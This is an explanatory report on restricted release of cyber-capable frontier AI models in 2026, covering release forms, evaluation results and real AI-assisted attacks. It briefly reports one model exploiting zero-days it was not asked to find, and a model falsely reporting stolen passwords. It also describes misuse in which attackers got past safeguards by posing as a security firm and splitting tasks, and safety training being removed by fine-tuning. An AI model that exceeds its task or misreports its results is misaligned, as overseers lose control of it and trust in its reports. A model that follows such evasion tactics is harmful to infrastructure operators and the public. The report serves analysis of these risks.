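# Why frontier AI models that threaten critical infrastructure are released under restriction, and how that practice may develop

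## Background: ways of releasing a model, and what is at stake

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. Since April 2026, companies that build these models have several times declined to offer their strongest ones to everyone, because the models could help attackers break into the software that power and water utilities, hospitals and banks depend on. The American developer Anthropic began the practice with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to about fifty organisations that maintain important software. Its rival OpenAI later put limits on its own models, and the US government became involved in deciding who could use which models. Under this practice, called restricted release, a developer offers a model, or its most dangerous functions, only to selected users.

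In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of its programme for partners, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's skill at breaking software to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. Anthropic did not build the model as a hacking tool. If its explanation is right, any developer that makes a model better at programming also makes it better at breaking software, whether or not the developer wants to.

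### The basic terms

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger public safety, the economy or the state, such as a town's water supply. It includes systems run by small operators as well as large dams and national grids. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples.

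Some of the computers in these places control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. Engineers call them operational technology, to distinguish them from office IT. At a waterworks, the controller that starts a pump is operational technology, while the computer that prints the water bills is office IT. An intruder in the billing system can steal data and cost the utility money, but one who reaches the controller may be able to stop the water supply.

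A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and therefore unpatched. Mythos Preview found one in OpenBSD, an operating system that has a reputation for security and is often used to run firewalls. The flaw let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it. Willison, an independent software developer, found a fix dated 25 March 2026 and traced the surrounding code back 27 years, which matches Anthropic's account (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The flaw stopped being a zero-day once OpenBSD's maintainers knew of it and could fix it, but a machine remains as easy to crash as before until its owner installs the patch.

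To attack a system through a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to break in or take control. Mythos Preview wrote one for the core of Linux, the software on most of the world's servers, by combining several flaws until an ordinary user's account gave complete control of the machine. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, whom Willison quotes, explained that each flaw in such a chain may be of little use alone. People who rank bugs one at a time can therefore underestimate the danger of a list of minor ones.

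Dual-use means useful for both protection and harm. The maintainers of OpenBSD used the result of the search that turned up the flaw to repair their system, but a criminal could have used the same result to disable firewalls. A model may be better at one use than the other. OpenAI described its model GPT-5.6 Sol as better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). But a developer cannot remove the harmful use and keep the protective one, because both begin with reading code and spotting what is wrong with it. The developer therefore has to decide who gets access to the skill and under what supervision.

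### Five forms of release

A developer can keep a model on its own servers and let customers use it through a website or an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another). Or it can publish the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Arguments about release tend to assume these are the only two options. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, instead describes six levels from fully closed to fully open, with the developer's control weakening as release becomes more open. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, object that the two-option framing mixes up how capable a system may become with who may have it.

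Most of the events of 2026 fell in the middle of that range, between a model that nobody outside the developer can use and one that any customer can use. They involved five forms of release.

| Form of release | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Use by its own staff | Everything | Everything, unless the weights leak |
| Selected partners | Use by a short list of known organisations | The model, its safeguards and the terms of use | Any partner's access |
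| Tiered access | Use in each tier, with more known about the users in the higher ones | The safeguards of each tier separately | One user's tier, or one function, while the rest keeps running |
| General release through a hosted service | Use by any registered customer, often with little known about who they are | The model and its safeguards, for everyone at once | Single accounts, or the whole model |
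| Open weights | Almost nothing that happens on other people's machines | Later versions only | Nothing that someone has already downloaded |

Internal use also carries risks. Before Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, it spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage the company's own systems, the first time it had held such a review. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, internal use began on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. While a model is used only internally, outside researchers cannot study it.

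When a developer releases a model only to selected partners, it adds contracts to technical controls. Anthropic's terms limited Mythos Preview to cybersecurity work. The stated aim in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* was to give defenders a "head start", meaning time with the capability before attackers can get its equal. A developer can monitor a few users more easily than many, but Solaiman points out that it cannot fully tell whether approved users are sharing their screens or passwords with others.

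Tiered access gives users different capabilities or safeguards depending on how thoroughly the developer has vetted them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic offered the public Fable 5, with safeguards against its use for hacking infrastructure, and offered a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to tier access within a single model, making GPT-6 Astra widely available but opening its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first. This is the form of release most likely to confuse news readers, because the same model can be both released and restricted at the same time.

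General release through a hosted service means offering the model to any paying or registered customer while the weights stay on servers the developer controls. OpenAI released Astra to the public this way on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed". According to Toh and Jain, a developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit the rate of use, detect odd behaviour, remove users, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. These powers apply to customers the developer has already let in, so they depend on somebody noticing the abuse. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a hosted model's protections through the service that let customers adapt it. The provider can at least detect such an attempt and cut off the account.

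Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of that for that copy. The user can retrain the model, remove its safeguards, connect it to other tools and pass the result on without the developer knowing. Removing safeguards is also cheap. In another experiment that Toh and Jain cite, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Developers also don't always choose when their weights become public. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

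The scale measures how much control the developer keeps, not how dangerous the model is. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, distinguishes between a model being available and being usable. People without the right hardware or skill may be unable to run an open-weight model, while a closed model with a simple chat window reaches a huge public, including some people who mean harm. Still, a capable attacker can pay for the hardware to run an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a hosted model can hinder the attacker by banning them from the service.

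### What a deployment norm is

A deployment norm is a shared expectation about who may use a model, when and with what safeguards, which developers follow even where no law requires it. One company's decision to hold back a model is not a norm, because it isn't shared. Nor is a company's written policy on what it will do whenever a model reaches some level of ability, which the company can later rewrite. The state enforces laws, which bind developers whether they agree or not, while norms depend on other developers, customers, staff and critics to put pressure on whoever breaks them.

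By this test, the withholding of Mythos Preview was a one-off decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to dangerous abilities, but the company stated in a footnote to the System Card that the policy had not required it to keep the model from general release. OpenAI's treatment of Astra was closer to policy. Its Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" cyber capability in advance, and the company concluded that Astra met the definition.

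Executive Order 14409 is mostly voluntary. Developers may show the government their models before other partners get them, and a clause in the Federal Register text states that this section does not authorize a compulsory licence. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic later in June was mandatory. AsiaOne describes a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply.

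These practices are not yet a norm, and some participants do not want a norm, or do not want this one. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, it said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful about companies copying one another. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that responsible practice at one firm leads others to follow, partly because recruits tell the firms they turned down why they did so. The Partnership on AI and Stanford University had earlier started a discussion by trying to reach agreement on release norms, but Solaiman (2023) still found no standards body to settle it.

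### Why general release was the default

Until early 2026, a company that finished a commercial model put it on sale to anyone. Restricted release departed from that norm. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. Developers had held models back before, but these were mostly research systems. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it studied the risks, and Google and DeepMind kept several systems entirely to themselves.

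Money explains much of the default. Developers rely on sales to recover the high cost of training a model, so each month of delay loses revenue and helps competitors. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei recalled that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and that the delay had "real commercial consequences".

There was also a reasonable argument from principle for broad access. If only a few firms and their chosen partners can use the best systems, those firms gain power over everyone else. Solaiman treats this as one of the main reasons for giving access at all, and OpenAI wrote, "We believe in broad access". Hosting seemed to make broad access practical, since a developer could sell to everyone and still refuse harmful requests or close accounts. OpenAI was still working on this basis in February 2026, when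 it deployed, with safeguards, the first model it rated "High" for cyber capability, one level below Critical.

Models had also not been good enough at attack to make developers decide whether to restrict them. In company tests that Willison quotes, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, almost never wrote a working exploit on its own. Of the reasons that had made broad release the default, this is the one that stopped holding in 2026. The commercial pressure and the case for broad access are as strong as before, which is a reason to doubt that developers will restrict models for longer than they feel they must. Anthropic said in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of Mythos Preview's class at scale, and Fable 5 reached the public in June, about two months later.

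Willison thought the caution was justified, because maintainers of widely used software were by then reporting many real flaws found with AI. But the restriction may also have been a sales pitch. On the day of the announcement, he remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz".

### Main dates in 2026

- **7 April:** Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general release.
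- **2 June:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary government review of the most cyber-capable models.
- **12 June:** An export-control letter from the Commerce Department leads Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.
- **26 June:** OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers at the government's request.
- **1 September:** OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability.
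- **30 November:** Anthropic makes public a pause in the general release of new frontier models, as reported by Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

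## What tests show frontier models can do in cyberattacks

In early 2024, the best available AI models could barely complete hacking exercises for beginners. By November 2026, two OpenAI models were taking over a simulated company network that security experts had spent five months building and hardening. Developers and governments rely on such results when deciding whether to restrict a model, so it matters what the testers asked the models to do. Some tests are short puzzles, which are cheap to run and easy to score. Others have a model work on current, real software, which gives a better idea of the danger but makes it harder to compare models.

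### Puzzles and exploit-writing benchmarks

In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a piece of text, the "flag", inside a deliberately flawed system, and the model has to use the flaw to read it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has a set of these challenges at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

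A puzzle, though, tests one skill at a time and is guaranteed to contain something to find. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved on to larger tests because puzzles are unrealistic, fairly simple, and hardly represent the monitoring that a real defender would have in place. A set of puzzles also can't be used to tell models apart once several of them score close to the maximum, as Mythos Preview did on Cybench, a well-known set of 40 professional-level challenges.

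Exploit-writing benchmarks are closer to real attacks because they use flaws that once existed in real software. Most of them give the model a description of a flaw and require it to write a working exploit, so they don't test whether it can find flaws, which an attacker also needs to do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns against conflating the two skills in its review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A model could be excellent at writing exploits but no better than older tools at finding flaws.

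The benchmarks also differ in what they count as success. In CyberGym, which contains 1,507 old flaws, the model only has to make the program crash. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and scores the model on a ladder of 16 capabilities, the highest of which is running any code inside the program. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, and gives credit only for that highest capability, although with standard protections switched off.

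GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI treated this result with caution because the flaws were already public and the answers might have been in the model's training data. The company therefore built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached the top result on these much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating far less text. But its score on the new set was only 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which also reports a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym.

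The drop from 100% to 39% probably shows, as noze argues, that the older benchmark is exhausted, but some of it may be due to how the flaws were chosen. ExploitBench includes only flaws that are known or strongly suspected to let an attacker run any code. Unless OpenAI chose its newer flaws in the same way, some of them may not allow this, and then no model could score 100%. The same problem affects ExploitGym, whose creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of its flaws permit the top result. If so, a score of 42.4% is about two thirds of the highest score any model could achieve.

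The more worrying result from the newer set is that GPT-6 Astra, while working on the flaws it had been given, discovered two zero-days that OpenAI hadn't asked it to find and used them as part of an exploit. OpenAI said in September that it was reporting both to the software's maintainers. It also cautioned that its published results are for the version vetted defenders get through a programme called Daybreak Blue, not the default version.

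### Cyber ranges

A real attack on an organisation takes dozens of steps across many machines, and the attacker has to recover when a step fails. To test whether models can do this, the AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through on its own.

"The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the AI Security Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The institute allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview was still improving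 as it approached that limit, so the institute expected it to do better with a higher one.

Mythos Preview could not finish the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system and is the test closest to critical infrastructure. The model got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the range, so the AI Security Institute advised against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

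In May the institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Most of the apparent progress over the month came from testing a stronger version that already existed. Epoch AI explains that testers had two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one from partway through development and a stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners on 7 April. The Cooling Tower result came from the stronger version, which about fifty organisations already had before the institute published its results.

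### Zero Energy

Both of those ranges contained a route that the designers had planted for the model to find, but the institute's next test, "Zero Energy", had no planted route. It simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, and its designers tried to secure it properly. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Any way through the network was therefore a mistake that these professionals had missed.

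The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the institute's tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs; a fault in the testing equipment cut short a twelfth. Its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

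The attacks were also cheap. Constantin gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy. The five months that some news coverage compared with the fastest run is the time people spent building the range.

The success rate surprised the testers, and so did the models' methods. Earlier models had mostly applied known techniques, but the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them and built their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its ranges before, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had also expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time. The National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive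 cyber capability demands a response* (2026) advised that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold inside the company. The runs are therefore good evidence that the models can go from a foothold to full control, but weak evidence that they can break in from the internet. The institute plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version.

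| Range | What it simulates | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview, partners' version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Mythos Preview, early version | None |
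| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Mythos Preview, partners' version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network, no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network, no planted route | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network, no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With so few runs, some of the differences between models may be luck. A model that finishes 3 runs in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Two equally good models that each succeed half the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons, so the step from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is not strong evidence of a real difference by itself. The Zero Energy result is much stronger evidence. A model with a true success rate of 75% would complete 12 runs out of 12 only about one time in thirty, and GPT-5.6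 Sol's failures make it hard to argue that the range was easy.

The exact success rate matters less when an attacker can try again. A model that breaks into a network in three of ten attempts is dangerous if each attempt costs a few hundred dollars and nobody notices the failures.

### Attacks on real software

Testers build cyber ranges specifically for tests. In the most realistic evaluations, they instead give a model current software or hardware and a goal, with no hint about whether any flaw exists.

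Irregular, a security company that evaluates frontier models, did this for GPT-6 Astra with a suite called FrontierCyber. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by how hard the company had predicted each challenge would be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
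| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Experts' expectations of difficulty are evidently a poor guide to how well a model will do, at least below the Elite level. This makes it hard to predict the next model's abilities from the tasks the current one fails.

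GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days during the tests. One, in a widely used open-source database, would let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Another let an app on an up-to-date phone alter or delete text messages without permission. A third was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

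OpenAI's own experts tested GPT-6 Astra on this kind of problem. In a hardened browser, the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several more flaws to give an ordinary account complete control, much as Mythos Preview had done with Linux. OpenAI cited this work as part of its reason for rating the model "Critical".

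Irregular was more cautious. It judged that the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to contradict OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and operating system, but the two may have had different targets in mind, since "hardened" has no agreed meaning and a system can have many protections without having every one available. The method probably matters too. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks under the same rules, whereas expert-led work has no fixed list of tasks and no success rate. Expert-led work can prove that a model is able to do something once, which is serious enough when the result is a working attack on a popular browser, but it can't establish how often the model would succeed or how much depended on the people who chose the target.

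### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making Mythos Preview sound formidable, and sceptics soon had a good argument that it was exaggerating. In the spring of 2026 the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it about as capable as Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a full simulated attack on a company. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 did not cause a wave of disasters, so sceptics could ask why Mythos had caused such alarm.

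People disagreed about how Mythos Preview compared with GPT-5.5 partly because they were using one name for different models. According to Epoch AI, the early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, and the sceptics who relied on its scores were right about that version. Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. Several of the benchmarks that people used for the comparison were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference.

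Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The partners' version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. These estimates are very uncertain, and their 90% ranges overlap (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5). But the newer and harder benchmarks consistently show that Mythos Preview was considerably better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

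The evidence that the model was better at finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers. But Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their code, and people who spend far more on looking for flaws will find more with almost any decent tool.

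The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, so they could compare it with earlier tools. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier scanners. The startup AISLE went further and claimed that the skill wasn't new, because even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. This argument is less convincing than the curl result, since recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is easier than searching a huge program for one.

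Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage there was mostly in judging which ones were real and serious. Mythos Preview can often check a flaw by writing an exploit for it, which saves human reviewers a great deal of work. If this is correct, Anthropic's restriction did little to stop attackers from finding flaws with AI. It mainly denied them the ability to turn a flaw into a working attack, a rarer ability that is more useful to criminals than to defenders.

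Nothing terrible followed the release of GPT-5.5, but this is weak evidence either way. GPT-5.5 was the weaker model, and attackers need time to adopt new tools. AI-assisted attacks did increase later. The National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But the agency added that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that attackers were often using cheap open models. Sceptics can therefore fairly reply that this increase had little to do with the rare skills that made Mythos Preview famous.

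Whether or not Anthropic oversold Mythos Preview in April, another developer had a better model within five months. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks with many stages, Mythos Preview completed 29% of its runs. Its successor, Mythos 5, completed 37% in June, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 59% by September.

### Where the tests differ from a real attack

The AI Security Institute switched off the cyber safeguards of the models it ran on Zero Energy. An ordinary customer who asked GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a company would run into refusals and monitoring, and the institute says its results do not describe the model in public use. This is still the right test for deciding whether to restrict a model, because it gives testers an idea of what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards, and of how much harm a vetted user with lighter safeguards could cause.

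None of the AI Security Institute's published ranges had a security team responding to the attack. Zero Energy had automated defences, but nobody was watching the alerts, and The Last Ones lacked even the defensive software that many companies have. The institute also pointed out that its April tests did not penalise a model for actions that would set off an alarm. In a real company, such actions might get an intruder removed within the hour. In a set of smaller tasks, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in attacking networks and in exploiting flaws, with a perfect average in both. But it had hardly improved at avoiding detection, the skill the ranges test least, scoring 52% against its predecessor's 51%.

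This is only limited reassurance, because many small organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, or at all. For them, a test range without defenders may be fairly realistic.

Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users. According to Thesis9, this could make an attack easier or harder, because the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. The models also had no internet access. The institute described its result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for reasons like these.

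Scores also depend heavily on the tools and budget that testers give a model. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models on their actions in a live environment, using network traffic and computer logs rather than the models' own accounts. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 46. Mythos was the only model that broke in from outside without a stolen password and then took control of the network, which partly fills the gap that Zero Energy's setup error left. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reported that Booz Allen changed the order by adding inexpensive attack software to Claude Sonnet 5, which had come 15th with 13 points. A developer that tests a model without such additions may decide it is safe to release and then find that customers have made it much more capable.

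For critical infrastructure, the biggest gap in the evidence concerns operational technology. Zero Energy and The Last Ones each copied an office network, and FrontierCyber's published examples involve a database, a browser and a phone. Only Cooling Tower simulated a plant, and one model succeeded on it three times in ten. There is now strong evidence that frontier models can take over the kind of office network that a water company or a hospital has, but much less evidence about what they could do after reaching industrial equipment such as pumps.

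## How a cyberattack reaches power, water and hospitals, and why that argues for restriction

An attacker who controls a water company's office network usually has to cross another barrier to reach the operational technology, which runs the plant, and then work out how the plant operates. In known attacks, AI has made attacking the office network much faster and cheaper, but it has so far done little to help with attacking the plant.

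### From an office computer to a pump

Most attacks start from an ordinary weakness, such as a stolen password or an unpatched machine exposed to the internet. From there the attacker explores the network, collects more passwords and tries to get administrator access. The attacker then looks for a link between the office network and the plant's network. An operator could keep the two completely separate, but managers want live production figures and engineers want to log in from home, so a machine is often connected to both.

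An intruder who gets across may still do little harm. If the intruder switches off one pump, the staff may switch it back on by hand. To do lasting damage, the intruder has to know what each valve does, what the safety systems will block and how the control room staff will respond, all of which differ from plant to plant.

Attackers can also halt a service without reaching any physical equipment. A hospital that loses its records and laboratory systems may have to send patients elsewhere, even though its scanners still work. In 2021 the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut the pipeline down after criminals locked some of its office computers. So a model that can take over an office network, as several did on the AI Security Institute's ranges, is a danger to infrastructure even if it can't control physical equipment.

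### The attack on Monterrey's water utility

One attacker has used AI to get most of the way along this path. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, a company that specialises in securing industrial equipment, describes how an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. One of the victims was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Another firm, Gambit Security, recovered the attacker's materials, and Dragos examined more than 350 items, mostly attack scripts written by AI.

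After getting into the utility's office network in January, the attacker told Claude to explore it. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment or real knowledge of it. Claude found a server that linked the plant's systems to the office, recognised what it was and rated it a valuable target. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically on the server's login page. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the operational technology.

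Claude gave the attacker speed and some knowledge they lacked. It wrote a 17,000-line attack program from publicly known techniques and fixed it whenever something failed. Dragos estimates that this cut days or weeks of work to hours. Claude also found the link to the plant within hours, which would normally take a person much longer. But it introduced no new techniques and nothing specific to industrial systems.

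The attacker used commercial models, and the attack was largely over before Anthropic's own staff began using Mythos Preview. The attempt on the plant failed when the passwords didn't work. A model that was good at writing exploits could then have looked for a flaw in the server's software. Nobody knows whether that would have worked, but skill at writing exploits is what set Mythos Preview apart from the models the attacker had.

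| Stage | What the attacker needs | What AI has added in known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | A password or an unpatched machine | Cheap, tireless searching across many targets |
| Spreading through the office | Attack tools and knowledge of common systems | A great deal: tools in hours, often with little supervision |
| Finding the link to the plant | Ability to recognise industrial software | A great deal at Monterrey |
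| Crossing to the plant | A password or an exploit for the linking machine | Little: the Monterrey attempt failed |
| Damaging equipment | Detailed knowledge of that plant | Nothing in the cases described here |

The bottom of the table may change quickly. Mythos Preview has had successes on Cooling Tower, so the lack of real attacks of this kind does not prove that models can't carry them out.

### Why operators are exposed

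Utilities buy pumps and turbines to last for decades, and the computers that control them often stay in service nearly as long. Manufacturers eventually stop issuing patches for these computers. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called such unsupported systems "strategic liabilities" in a joint warning (the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026)).

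Even when a patch exists, installing it may mean stopping the machine. A water company can't restart a treatment works every time a supplier issues an update, and an untested patch could itself cause a failure. Operators therefore tend to wait for planned maintenance, and until then their systems stay unpatched while anyone can read about the flaw. The Five Eyes agencies warned that delays are especially risky for operational systems with long update cycles.

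AI is also adding to the backlog of patches. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". In November the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the Linux project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). These patches help operators who can install them, but many operators have spent too little on their systems for years. NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes British organisations' exposure to "tech on the cheap".

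Small operators have the least protection. A town's waterworks may have a handful of employees, none working on security, and a contractor who maintains the computers. Such utilities were long safe mainly because they weren't worth a skilled attacker's time. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents remove this protection, because an attacker who can cheaply try thousands of targets needs very few successes to profit.

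An attack is worth trying when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff is greater than the cost of the attempt. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an NCSC figure of about £65 for one full attempt by a model at a simulated company network. If one attempt in a hundred worked, each success would cost £6,500, which even a modest ransom would cover. If human specialists charged £5,000 per attempt, each success would cost £500,000 at the same success rate, and a waterworks would be safe from anyone who cared only about money. The real numbers will differ, partly because the models in that test got only a little over halfway. But a large fall in the cost of an attempt matters most to victims who were previously too small to be worth attacking.

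### What attackers have done with AI so far

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to spy on about thirty organisations, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The operators had persuaded the model that they worked for a security firm and had split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless.

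Some security experts doubted the 80 to 90 per cent figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic estimated it from its own records. Even if the figure is right, it measures how much of the work Claude did, not how difficult that work was. People still chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude and decided when to go further. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work.

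Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, finds that the method still spread to every kind of attacker it investigated, even a lone French-speaking activist. A group in China that included two undergraduates automated its search for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Criminals who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the charging current of car chargers in customers' homes, though nobody appears to have confirmed this. All these attackers used Anthropic's ordinary models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos.

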